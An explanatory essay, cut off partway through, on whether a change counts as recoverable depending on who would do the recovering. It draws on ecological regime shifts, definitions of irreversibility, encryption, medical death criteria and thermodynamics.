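# Whether recoverability depends on who is doing the recovering

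## How systems return, or fail to return, after a disturbance

People call a change reversible, or recoverable, when whatever changed can return to its earlier condition or to another that counts as good enough. This judgment often depends on the person, community or state that would have to undo the change, and on the tools and time they have, as well as on the change itself. How far it depends on them matters wherever a rule treats reversible harm more lightly than irreversible harm, whether to a fishery, the climate or an AI system. Much of the vocabulary comes from ecology, where researchers have spent half a century asking why some damaged lakes, forests and grasslands recover and others do not.

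Suppose shrubs such as dogwood and sumac have spread over a fifth or more of a piece of tallgrass prairie in north-eastern Kansas, and two people want the grass back. A rancher can take the cattle off the land and burn it. A neighbour can do the same and also keeps goats, which eat shrubs.

The rancher's prospects of clearing woody plants with fire seem poor, judging by *High‐intensity fire and long‐term destocking causes top kill* (Nippert‐Churchman, Ratajczak and Schmidt, 2026). The study compared two prairie catchments of a little over 50 hectares each, both free of grazing animals since 1980. In April 2021 an accidental wildfire with flames of about ten metres crossed one, and nine days later the other burned in an ordinary, mild prescribed fire. In the wildfire catchment, woody plants covered 20% of the ground in 2020, 7% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. After the mild fire, woody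 cover fell from 24% to 19%, then rose to 32%. Burning more often does not seem to help either. In an experiment at the same research station, Collins and colleagues burned shrubby ground every year for 20 years and saw no decline in shrub area.

The neighbour might do better. O'Connor and colleagues, also working nearby, simulated browsing by animals for three years, which halved the shrubs' stores of starch. After a fire, shrub cover fell by 90%. That decline alone does not restore the prairie, and a herd of goats may not have the same effect as simulated browsing. Still, on this evidence, the neighbour could plausibly restore a hillside that looks close to hopeless for the rancher.

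### A ball in a landscape with two valleys

Two terms help explain why the shrubs persist. The *state* of a system is the set of values, at a given moment, of the variables an observer has chosen to describe it, such as the amounts of grass and shrubs. A *disturbance* is an event, such as a drought or a fire, that changes the state.

*Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003) explains the theory with a ball on a hilly surface. Each point on the surface is a possible state of the system, and the ball marks its current state. Left alone, the ball rolls downhill. A valley, which ecologists call a basin of attraction, is a set of states that all lead to the same resting place. The prairie has a grassy valley and a shrubby valley with a ridge between them. A small disturbance pushes the ball part of the way up the side, and it rolls back. This is *self-recovery*,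 a return by the system's own processes without deliberate repair. A larger push sends the ball over the ridge, and it stays in the other valley after the pushing stops. The ridge is a *threshold*, and the lasting move from one self-maintaining state to another is a *regime shift*.

The valleys get their shape from *feedback*, in which a change in one part of a system alters other parts, which then affect the first. Dry grass carries fire, and fire kills shrub seedlings, so a grassy prairie tends to stay grassy. Once shrubs are established, feedback favours them instead. A single shrub can grow into a thicket of more than 50 square metres, with 75% less fine fuel at its centre than in open grass, so fires burn weakly there. If a fire does kill the stems, the plant resprouts from its underground reserves. Browsing seems to succeed where fire alone fails because it depletes those reserves.

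The ball can also change valleys when the ground moves under it. Heavy grazing, fire suppression and rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, which favours shrubs over prairie grasses, all make the grassy valley shallower. Eventually a trivial event is enough to tip the ball across, or the valley disappears. Anyone who wants to repair the damage can likewise push the ball or reshape the ground, but they may not be able to do both. A Kansas rancher, for example, can burn a hillside but can do almost nothing about carbon dioxide.

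Restoring the old conditions is often not enough to restore a system's old state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grass gives way to shrubs once a range carries more than 50 cattle. Cutting the herd to 49 will not bring the grass back, because shrubs are also stable at 49 cattle and have already taken over. The herd may have to shrink to 10 before the shrubs stop being stable and the grass returns. Between 10 and 50 cattle, the range can be in either state, depending on its history. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, use the standard name *hysteresis* for this pattern, in which the forward and backward switches happen under different conditions. They also show that a one-line equation is enough to produce it.

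The two switches can be so far apart that one is out of reach. In the arid cattle country of the western United States, trees and shrubs such as mesquite have replaced grass over large areas. C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) discusses this case, including a 17-year study in which Glendening varied the intensity of grazing. Once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, even removing all the cattle did not bring the grass back. One can read this as a backward switch that lies somewhere below zero cattle. A rancher who can only change the size of the herd cannot reach it, so somebody has to remove the trees.

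Some large and lasting changes occur in systems with only one stable state, and removing the pressure lets these systems return to it. Walker and Meyers (2004) built a database of regime shifts partly to separate these cases from those with several stable states. The two are hard to tell apart in the field. Scheffer and colleagues warn that a sudden jump may be only a steep response to changing conditions. Finding a self-reinforcing feedback does not prove there are several stable states, because the feedback may be too weak to create them. Beisner and colleagues point out that even a system with two stable states may not show hysteresis, because it can return along the same path it took out.

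For a time, many ecologists doubted that multiple stable states existed outside models. In *A Journey of Discovery*, Holling (2006) recalls that Sousa and Connell searched published records of animal populations in the 1980s and found no evidence of multiple stable states. Holling replied that the records were too short. Their 45 years of data on the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers in eastern Canada, covered about one cycle of boom and bust, and a proper test would need perhaps 150 years. The reply is fair, but it also implies that the theory came before strong field evidence, and Holling himself describes the evidence in 1973 as only suggestive. In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) found that most of the support was still indirect. They put more trust in experiments that manipulate a system and check for hysteresis.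 The Kansas and mesquite studies come close to that standard, since in both the shrubs stayed after the supposed cause of the change was gone.

### Two things called resilience

Holling used the budworm to separate two properties that ecologists had treated as one. In his 1973 paper, *stability* is a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. *Resilience* is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same basic relationships among its parts.

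The budworm forest has very little stability, in the sense of constancy. Six outbreaks have occurred since the early 1700s, and the insect has been exceedingly rare in between. Each outbreak kills most of the balsam fir in the mature stands and leaves the spruce, which is less vulnerable, and the birch, which the budworm does not attack. Young fir then grows back thickly and crowds the other trees, until a run of dry years coincides with a mature fir forest and the insect escapes its predators again. Yet the insect and all three kinds of tree have persisted, and Holling judged the system's resilience enormous. The outbreaks are part of the reason they persist, because without them the fir would squeeze out the spruce and birch.

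A steadily managed pasture can have the opposite profile. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, describes grasslands in eastern and southern Africa where wild herds once grazed in intense bursts. The land kept two kinds of grass, because the bursts favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and the periods between them favoured more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the bursts with a moderate, constant number of cattle. The productive grasses then outcompeted the others every year, and yields looked excellent. Such a pasture may recover quickly from ordinary setbacks, but woody shrubs take over after a drought that the old mixture would have survived.

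In that later paper, Holling renamed the two properties. *Engineering resilience* is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and speed of return to it, roughly what the 1973 paper called stability. *Ecological resilience* is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes. The renaming did not end the confusion. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) reports up to 70 definitions of resilience and notes that the engineering sense usually does not account for alternative stable states. "Resilience" without an adjective is best kept for Holling's 1973 sense.

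The landscape gives engineering and ecological resilience separate mathematical definitions. Let x be the state and V(x) the height of the ground, and let the system slide downhill at the rate dx/dt = −V′(x). If x* is the bottom of a valley, a small displacement from x* shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where k = V″(x*) is the curvature of the valley floor. A larger k means a faster return, so k measures engineering resilience. Ecological resilience is the distance from x* to the ridge, which can't be calculated from k because k depends only on the shape of the ground at x*.

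A hypothetical pasture with a recovery rate of k = 2 per year sheds about 86% of a small displacement within a year. If its threshold is only 5 percentage points of shrub cover away from its resting state, though, an invasion of 6 points changes it permanently. Another pasture, with k = 0.1 and a threshold 40 points away, takes ten years to shed 63% of a small displacement but can recover from any single invasion of less than 40 points. Recovery rate and distance to the threshold interact when disturbances come in quick succession, because a slow system may be disturbed again while it is still closer to its threshold than it was at rest.

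### Where the repairer comes in

Neither definition includes a repairer, and both would make sense on a planet without people. People appear in Holling's 1973 paper mostly as a source of disturbance, through fishing fleets on the Great Lakes, cattle, and the building of a Roman road that upset a small Italian lake in about 171 BC. Holling also described systems that need intervention to recover. Mesquite country can return to grass only through "an explicit reduction of the trees and shrubs", and in 1996 he wrote that some altered ecosystems come back only with "explicit management intervention", and even then not reliably. He did not address who would intervene or at what cost, which was reasonable for an ecologist studying what systems do on their own.

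*Resilience* (Schweitzer, 2026) describes the standard engineering picture, in which an earthquake destroys a bridge and outside authorities decide whether to rebuild it. The bridge cannot recover by itself, so a graph of its "recovery" over the following years largely records what the authorities decided and could pay for.

*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) extended resilience theory to include people. It considers social–ecological systems, each made up of a community and the land or water it depends on, and divides their resilience into four aspects. Latitude is how much a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, resistance is how hard it is to change, and precariousness is how close it already is to the point where it can no longer recover. Panarchy is the influence of larger and smaller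 systems, as when a national market or a distant war disrupts a village.

*Adaptability* is the capacity of the actors in a system to influence its resilience. They can do this through any of the four aspects, by moving a threshold, moving the system relative to it, making it harder or easier to reach, or dealing with pressures from other scales. A single fire on the Kansas prairie moves the system within its basin, whereas a permanent herd of browsers would change the basin itself. On this account, adaptability determines whether a community can stay out of a bad regime and whether it can return from one. Two communities on identical land can therefore differ in what they can recover, which neither of Holling's measures could express.

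This idea is imprecise in two ways that bear on whether recoverability depends on the agent. Walker and colleagues treat adaptability as a property of the actors collectively, although they accept that groups at different levels disagree about which stable state is the good one. They also define latitude by a threshold beyond which recovery is "difficult or impossible". How difficult recovery is depends on who is attempting it, but whether it is impossible may not, so a definition of recoverability relative to a named agent has to distinguish the two.

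*Transformability*, their other addition, is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the existing one has become untenable. In south-eastern Zimbabwe, decades of ranching had degraded the range and the terms of trade for cattle had declined. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches became a few large wildlife conservancies. The owners removed the livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. They found a way out without recovering the cattle pasture, which people there no longer needed. But they did not fully control whether the new arrangement would last. Walker and colleagues mention Zimbabwe as a place where autocratic government at a higher level set such changes back.

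People who call damage irreversible may mean that the system will not return by itself, that no one could restore it, or that those who could restore it will not. Holling's two measures concern self-recovery, and adaptability mostly concerns what people could do. Whether they will do it also depends on what they want and who has the authority to decide.

The woodlands of Botswana and northern Tanzania will not regrow by themselves while so many animals eat the tree seedlings, but people could restore them by reducing the herds. The woodlands grew up from the 1890s, after cattle plague and elephant hunting had thinned out these animals, which suggests that reducing the herds would work again. People and dense elephant populations are now destroying the woodlands. Scheffer and colleagues call the loss "probably irreversible" unless herbivore numbers fall again, which they think unlikely because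 the national parks want to attract tourists, a policy that a parks authority could change.

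## Defining reversibility relative to an agent

Calling the loss of a woodland irreversible is confusing when a parks authority could reverse it, but the literal meanings of the word are no more useful. In one sense every change is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and never gets that time back. In another sense no change is irreversible, because somebody with enough time, energy and resources could in principle undo its effects. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) describes both senses, citing Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001). Neither sense is useful for a rule that treats irreversible harm more strictly, because such a rule has to distinguish some changes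 from others.

One reading concerns events and the other concerns states. Nobody can repeat a dated event such as the lost afternoon, but people usually want to recover a state, such as a clean lake or a working kitchen, which they do by making further changes. A family that rebuilds its kitchen in June has not cancelled the fire in March, but it can cook again. *Irreversible loss* (2022) likewise rejects the objection that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible in a certain sense. Some changes may be beyond every agent, so the claim that anyone with "enough" resources could undo anything may be false. Even where it is true, what counts as enough depends on who has to find the resources, since a village may be unable to raise a sum that a government spends in an hour.

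Pols and Romijn therefore make reversibility depend on "the capacities, values and resources of those affected". On their definition, a change is irreversible for a party X when three conditions all hold. First, X can expect the effects to last for at least X's lifetime. Second, X lacks, and cannot acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them. Third, the change has either destroyed something that X has reason to consider non-substitutable or created something, such as nuclear waste, that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

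The agent can be one person or the whole of humanity. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity could not reverse it even by working together, and they give the death of a language's last speaker as an example. A change is locally irreversible if only some people are unable to reverse it. For example, a local community may be unable to repair large-scale deforestation that a coordinated international effort could deal with. The Tanzanian government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on land that smallholders farmed. The leases are irreversible for the farmers, though they may not be for the country.

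This definition treats X as both the party that suffers the effects and the party whose capacities count, but these are often different parties. Pols and Romijn discuss an anti-gay law that the government can repeal but the people it harms cannot. If the government is likely to repeal the law in five years, its effects will not last a lifetime, so under the definition it is not irreversible for those people, even though they are powerless to change it. Pols and Romijn avoid this problem by advising policy-makers to treat any law without an expiry date as permanent. It seems simpler to name the *recovering agent*, the party who would carry out the recovery, separately from whoever suffers the change. The law is then recoverable by the government but not by the people it harms.

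An agent's lifetime is also an awkward measure of duration. States can last for centuries, so 150 years of pollution might not count as irreversible for a state, while almost any setback would count as irreversible for a company in its final year. It is better to state a time limit outright.

### Time, cost and substitutes

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Verbruggen measures it with three variables: how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and whether a substitute exists. Substitutability depends on how much people value a thing's strict identity relative to its function. A commuter whose bicycle is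 stolen can replace it with any bicycle that works, but a collector may want that particular one.

A full definition should keep all three variables, but ability and cost both depend on the agent. A national treasury can easily spend a million dollars to revoke a decision, while most villages could not afford to and so could not recover. Verbruggen accepts that the crucial terms need specifying case by case, and the agent should be one of them.

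Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks what each applies to and whether it is evaluative as well as descriptive. In thermodynamics, roughly, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy, as when milk mixes into coffee. This sense involves no agent and covers nearly everything that happens, including plenty of damage that people routinely repair. A freezer, for example, turns water back into ice but warms the kitchen, so total entropy still rises. In medicine, people usually call an injury irreversible when neither the body nor any treatment can restore the lost function, so the label depends on which treatments exist. In economics, the typical case is an investment that the owner cannot get back, such as a specialised factory that nobody else would buy. The medical and economic senses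 therefore involve a recovering agent, although people rarely name one.

### A definition with every term stated

Take a recovering agent A, a damaged state s and a *target state* T, meaning the state or range of states that counts as recovered. Let H be the time allowed, B the highest acceptable cost, p the lowest acceptable chance of success and σ the behaviour of everyone else. Then:

*A can recover T from s within H, at a cost of at most B and with a probability of at least p, given σ, if and only if A has a plan π such that P(reaching T within H at a cost of at most B | s, π, σ) ≥ p.*

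The state s includes A's condition, since the damage may have reached A's money, health or tools. T may have to require that the result last. The Kansas wildfire cut woody cover to 7%, but the shrubs soon grew back, so the fire reached a target of less than 10% woody cover but not a target of less than 10% for five years running.

Time, cost and probability trade off against one another. Suppose reseeding a bare hillside takes a year, costs $10,000 and works 30% of the time, regardless of earlier attempts. Five attempts give a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of success, and seven give 92%. An owner who wants a 90% chance therefore needs up to seven years and $70,000. For an owner with only five years or $50,000, the hillside is recoverable if p, the required probability of success, is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

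The budget B is a limit chosen by whoever makes the judgment, and it is separate from A's wealth, which limits the plans A has. A rich owner might be able to spend $70,000 on a hillside worth $20,000, but most people would still call that too expensive. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) observes that "irreversible" may in practice mean that the people involved have decided a change is too costly to reverse.

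A's plans include buying tools, learning a skill and asking for help, in line with Pols and Romijn's condition that X cannot *acquire* what it lacks. A's plans also include waiting, so if a lake will clear by itself within H, any agent who can leave it alone can recover it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, defines irreversibility by natural recovery alone.

### An encrypted file

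Whether something can be recovered sometimes depends almost entirely on who is trying to recover it. Encryption scrambles a file with a secret key, and in the simplest systems the same key unscrambles it. The owner has the key and restores the file in seconds. An outsider has to search for it, and if the key is 128 bits long, there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities. Testing them all at 10¹⁸ keys a second would take roughly 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The chance of finding the key within a year is about one in ten trillion.

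The contents of the disk are the same for both people. The owner simply has 16 bytes of information that the outsider lacks.

The definition must also restrict what counts as a plan. A must be able to follow the plan using information A has or can get, and the probability of success must account for what A does not know. Without this restriction, the outsider would count as able to restore the file in seconds, since anyone with a keyboard can type the correct key. The outsider can plan to type one particular key, with a success probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, but cannot plan to type "whichever key is right" without a way to tell which one that is.

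Philosophers who study ability make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes someone who rolls a six with a fair die. That person had the *simple* ability to roll a six, since it happened, but not the *intentional* ability, which requires some control over the result. Recoverability needs something closer to intentional ability, because otherwise any accidental repair would show that the agent could have repaired the damage.

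The outsider may also have better plans than guessing, such as asking the owner for the key or seeking a court order that makes the owner hand it over. Whether these plans work depends on σ, so the figure of 10¹³ years applies only to guessing. But if somebody overwrites the file and no copy exists, neither the outsider nor the owner can recover it, even with the key.

### What an agent can do and what it will do

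Whether an agent recovers something depends on its means, knowledge, authority, coordination and will. Only will is clearly separate from what the agent *can* do, though parts of authority and coordination are harder to classify.

Means are the tools, money, labour and other resources that a repair uses. A trained tennis player without a racquet, miles from a court, has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *general* ability to serve. She has the *specific* ability only when she is standing at the line with a ball and racquet. Recovery requires the specific ability, but an agent may be able to acquire it within the time allowed. A dredging crew whose machine is a week away cannot clear a blocked harbour by tomorrow, but it may be able to within a month.

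The means of reversing a loss often lie outside the agent's own body and skills. Shemie, whose view of death *The ethics of donation and transplantation* disputes, notes that whether a patient's circulation can be restored depends partly on where the heart stops and which interventions are available there. It also depends on when the heart stops. Molina Pérez (2022), in *Brain death debates*, calls a loss *relatively* irreversible if people cannot reverse it in one context but might in another, and *absolutely* irreversible if no present or future technology could reverse it. Most cardiac arrests were irreversible in the nineteenth century because nobody had today's resuscitation techniques.

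An agent can have the knowledge to do something without the means, or the reverse. A retired ski instructor may still know how to ski but be physically unable to, and a new owner may have all the right equipment but not know how to use it. The agent also has to notice the damage in time. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers on day 31 that someone has deleted its accounts. For a month it had the means to restore them, but it had no plan that would have done so in time, because nothing would have prompted it to start.

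Authority can mean either legal power or permission. Legal power is part of what an agent "can" do, because without it the attempt fails. A citizen cannot repeal a law by announcing that it no longer applies, but parliament can by voting. The role of permission is disputed in medicine. Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues (2011), in *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, object to taking organs from patients two to ten minutes after their circulation stops. Defenders argue that the loss of circulation is irreversible by then, partly because the patient has refused resuscitation and doctors must respect that. Joffe and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Don Marquis, reply that an act can be wrong and still be possible. Someone's fine china is no less fragile because it would be wrong to smash it. Similarly, a doctor who respects a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood can truthfully say that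 a transfusion would have saved the patient.

Marquis's argument seems right. A doctor who must not give a transfusion is still able to give one, and a person who wants to count only lawful plans should say so. Molina Pérez includes the ethical and political framework among the things that affect whether doctors can reverse a loss. This is consistent with Marquis's argument if the framework has its effect by determining, for instance, which hospitals have ventilators.

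Coordination matters when the recovering agent is a group. Suppose a dozen villages pump water from the same aquifer, which would refill if they all stopped for ten years. No single village can refill it, because the others' pumping is part of σ. Some combination of the villages' actions would work, but that is not enough to make the group able to recover the aquifer, just as the existence of a working sequence of keystrokes was not enough for the outsider at the keyboard. The group also needs some way to agree on a joint plan and keep to it, such as a council with the power to fine. Without one, it has at most simple ability, like the person who rolls a six.

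Whether A *will* recover T depends on which plan A actually follows. The best-known philosophical theory of ability, the *conditional analysis*, holds that people are able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. On this view, "can" leaves open whether anyone will try. Let q(π) be the probability that the plan π reaches T within the limits of time and cost. A *can* recover T if q(π) ≥ p for at least one of A's plans. A *will* recover T, with probability at least p, if q(π₀) ≥ p for the plan π₀ that A will actually follow. Since π₀ is one of A's plans, "will" implies "can", but not the reverse.

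*The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* describes a related distinction, made by the neurologist James Bernat, between irreversible and permanent loss. A loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore the function. It is permanent if the function will not return on its own and nobody will restore it. Every irreversible loss is permanent, but some losses are permanent only because nobody acts. Marquis imagines a physician, Fred, who refuses to resuscitate his rival Joe, although resuscitation would have worked. If permanent meant the same as irreversible, Joe would have been dead as soon as he collapsed, and Fred would have done nothing wrong, because he had no duty to resuscitate a corpse. Like Joe's loss of function, the loss of the Botswana woodlands may well be permanent, but it is recoverable by anyone with the power to reduce the herds.

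The distinction between what an agent can do and what it will do is less clear when the agent is unable to try. Someone with a severe phobia of water might swim across a pool if she tried, but she may be incapable of trying. An organisation is in a similar position if its rules forbid anyone to put a proposal on the agenda. If A cannot begin a plan, it seems fair to say that A does not have that plan. But it may be hard to tell whether A could not begin or merely did not want to, and an agent who prefers not to act has a reason to obscure the difference.

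### Whether more options always help

On the Kansas prairie, the neighbour with goats can do everything the rancher can and more, so the neighbour should be able to recover whatever the rancher can. This *monotonicity* claim holds for any two agents if one has all the other's options and more, and nothing else changes.

Suppose the rancher can recover T. By definition, the rancher has a plan π that reaches T within the limits of time and cost with probability at least p. The neighbour has every plan the rancher has, including π. If π costs the same and works equally well for the neighbour, and everyone else behaves as before, it succeeds with the same probability, so the neighbour can recover T as well. In symbols, if the rancher's set of plans Π₁ is contained in the neighbour's set Π₂, then the highest value of q(π) over Π₁ cannot exceed the highest value over Π₂.

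By the same reasoning, a recoverable change stays recoverable if the budget grows or the target widens. The reasoning also supports Pols and Romijn's idea of universal irreversibility. If humanity acting together cannot undo a change, no person or country can, provided that humanity could carry out any plan open to one of its members.

The claim can fail when other people respond to the extra option. Suppose criminals encrypt the records of two clinics, and the acceptable cost of recovery is $100,000 for each. The criminals know that one clinic has no money, so they give up after a week and send it the key. The other has insurance, so they demand $2 million and wait. The insured clinic has every option the poor one has, but only the poor one can recover its records for $100,000 or less. The insured clinic's ability to pay changed what the criminals did, so σ differed between the two clinics.

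The power to break a promise can be a disadvantage in the same way. A government that can cancel any contract may be unable to find lenders for a 20-year replanting scheme, whereas lenders may trust a government whose courts would enforce its contracts. An agent may be able to avoid this problem by publicly giving up the option, for example by accepting the jurisdiction of a foreign court. Giving it up is then one of the agent's plans, and if that plan is quick and believable enough and takes few enough resources, the extra option does no harm.

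The claim applies only when the better-equipped agent has all the other's options, and some apparent counterexamples don't meet this condition. Goats need food and fences, so the neighbour who keeps them may have less money for burning. A large committee in which every member has a veto may be unable to carry out a plan that two of its members could have finished alone. The claim is also only about what agents can do, so someone with 40 options may still choose worse than someone with two.

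### Relative to an agent, but still a fact

If recoverability depends on the agent, it might seem a matter of opinion. For example, a company that has poisoned a river could call the damage reversible because a rich state could clean it up, while the people downstream could call it irreversible because they cannot clean it up themselves.

Both statements may be true without truth being a matter of opinion. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term *affordances* for features such as the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail. Whether a trail is walkable depends on the walker as well as the ground, and the walker can be wrong about it. Agents can likewise be wrong about what they can recover. For example, a rancher may be sure that one intense fire will clear the shrubs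 permanently, but the Kansas wildfire suggests otherwise.

A relation can also change while the damaged thing itself stays the same. If the owner of the encrypted file loses the only copy of the key, the file becomes practically unrecoverable, although the bits on the disk haven't changed. A person becomes an orphan in much the same way, when their parents die.

But someone has to choose the agent, target, deadline, budget and probability, and those choices reflect what people care about. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility in environmental research a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. They examined 91 scientific papers that made substantive use of "reversible", "irreversible" or related terms, and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition. Without one, it is easy to slip from "a rich state could clean this river" to "this river will recover", or from "nobody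 is willing to pay" to "nothing can be done". Stating the agent and the other conditions lets readers see what was chosen, though it doesn't settle which ones to use.

The objection is stronger when people use irreversibility to define something that should not depend on who is nearby. Joffe and colleagues cite an example from Truog, in which three patients are in the same physiological state after their circulation has stopped. Doctors declare the first dead and take her organs, and they begin resuscitating the second. The third would have been treated as a donor too, but her parents changed their minds after five minutes. If death depends on what doctors intend, only the first patient is dead. Marquis objects that death is a state of a body. Defining death by what the nearest doctor *can* do would cause similar trouble, because a person could be dead on a mountain while someone in the same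 condition was alive in a hospital corridor. It would be better to define death relative to one fixed and very capable agent, such as the best-equipped hospital of the day, although the boundary would still move as medicine improved.

### Harmlessness, resilience and compensation

A reversible change can do a great deal of harm. Suppose a factory contaminates a village's well and cleans it completely two years later. The water is back in its target state, but the villagers have spent two years carrying water from elsewhere, and anyone who fell ill in the first week may still be ill. Whether those people recover is a separate question, with its own target and its own agents. Irreversible changes can be good, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example. They call an irreversible change an irreversible harm for a party only if that party has reason to consider at least one of its effects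 harmful. Keeping a change reversible has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*, but a small irreversible harm can be preferable to a terrible one that somebody can eventually repair.

Recoverability also differs from *resilience* in Holling's sense, the capacity to absorb disturbance. A vegetable garden has little resilience, since a few weeks of neglect can ruin it, but a competent gardener can restore it in a season. Arid grassland may absorb decades of moderate grazing and then be very hard to restore once mesquite has taken over. Pols and Romijn blur this distinction by using "resilience" for the human capacity to reverse harms and recover from them, which is much closer to what "recoverable" means here.

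*Compensation* means giving something of value in place of what was lost, without restoring it. In an example Pols and Romijn take from Humphrey, a loaf of bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is no substitute for it. The bread may be worth more than the water, but the person is still thirsty. A second glass of water would be a substitute, because the first mattered as something to drink.

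Whether a replacement counts as recovery therefore depends on the target. Pols and Romijn point out that people can value the Eiffel Tower as that particular tower, and an exact copy would not bring it back for them. The copy would do for a visitor who only wants the view. The same is true of an overwritten file. The owner of a film bought from an online shop can download it again and lose only an hour. If the file held the only photographs of the owner's grandmother, an insurer can pay for the disk and compensate the owner generously for distress, but nobody can recover the photographs.

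## Changes that no agent can undo

Once someone has overwritten the only photographs of a grandmother, it makes no difference who tries to restore them. Losses like this are the strongest case against a wholly relational view of recoverability. The definition can still describe them as changes from which no agent can recover, whatever its resources or deadline, but what happened to the disk explains the loss, and naming an agent adds nothing to the explanation.

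There seem to be four separate reasons why no agent could undo a change. The information needed to rebuild the old state may no longer exist. A particular person or animal may have died, and no substitute would do. Knowledge may have spread to too many people to be made secret again. Finally, a repair may need more usable energy than exists, or a signal that travels faster than light. Such claims need care because it is easy to mistake what nobody can undo yet for what nobody could ever undo, and in physics the boundary between the two has moved.

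### Energy that people cannot lay hold of

If you drop a hot stone into a bucket of cold water, the two soon reach the same temperature. No energy has disappeared, but the stone's heat could have driven a small engine before and now cannot. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called this an "absolute waste" of the mechanical energy "available to man" in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852). This one-way evening out of heat is a form of the second law of thermodynamics.

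James Clerk Maxwell defined dissipated energy by what an agent can do with it. In an 1878 encyclopaedia article, which Today in Science History's *James Clerk Maxwell Quotes on Energy* reproduces, he described it as energy "which we cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure". He compared it to a neatly written notebook, which doesn't look confused to the owner, who understands it, or to someone who cannot read, but looks hopelessly confused to anyone else who can. Likewise, a being that could use no energy would have no notion of dissipated energy, and nor would one that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment. Energy seems to become unusable only to beings in between, such as people.

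In a letter of 1867, Maxwell had already described how the more capable being could operate. Two vessels of gas share a wall with a small hole and a sliding door. The being watches the molecules and lets slow ones out of the hot vessel and fast ones in from the cold one. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder, without any work. Maxwell wrote that people could in principle do the same, but added, "Only we can't, not being clever enough."

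Most physicists now think that a being could not beat the second law overall through cleverness alone. The being has to record what it sees, and clearing one bit of its memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but it is enough to cancel whatever the being gains. An agent can therefore restore a temperature difference, as a freezer does, only by using up usable energy from somewhere else. If everything were at one temperature and there were no other source of usable energy, no agent could repair anything. Ordinary repairs are nowhere near that limit, so the energy they need does not make them impossible.

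Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, made a similar point about entropy, which never falls in an isolated system according to the second law. In Boltzmann's formula S = k log W, W measures the range of microscopic arrangements a gas might have, given its volume, temperature and so on. Jaynes read W as a measure of both the experimenter's ignorance of the exact arrangement and their control over it. An experimenter who can set only a few large-scale quantities cannot narrow the range further. Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason.

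Jaynes later illustrated this with an imaginary example. A chemist mixes two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart and sees no change, so there is nothing to undo. Then someone discovers a solvent that dissolves one kind but not the other. The same mixing now counts as a loss, because people could have used the solvent to extract work from it. The mixing can be reversed, but separating half a mole of each kind at room temperature takes at least RT ln 2 of work (R is the gas constant and T the temperature), or 1.7 kilojoules, roughly the energy needed to lift a person by one storey.

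Other physicists reject this account of entropy. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends Boltzmann's version, in which entropy belongs to the individual system, and argues that only this version matches the second law away from equilibrium. If so, "anthropomorphic" may be the wrong word for entropy. But what people can do with a gas would still depend on their valves and solvents, so its recoverability would depend on who is doing the recovering.

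### An echo from a silent sample

A system's order can also survive when it seems to be gone. In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) put liquids such as glycerine in a strong magnetic field. Hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny spinning magnets, and slightly more line up with the field than against it. A short pulse of radio waves tips their combined magnetism 90 degrees away from the field. The nuclei then circle the field's direction, like tilted tops, about 30 million times a second. At first they circle in step, which produces a signal in a coil around the sample.

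The signal soon dies away because the field is slightly stronger in some parts of the sample than in others, and nuclei in a stronger field circle faster. The nuclei get out of step until they point in every sideways direction and cancel out, so the order appears lost to anyone watching the signal.

After a time τ, Hahn applied a second pulse identical to the first. After another interval τ, the signal returned without further intervention, as a *spin echo*. In one set of photographs the pulses were half a millisecond apart, so the echo appeared a millisecond after the first pulse.

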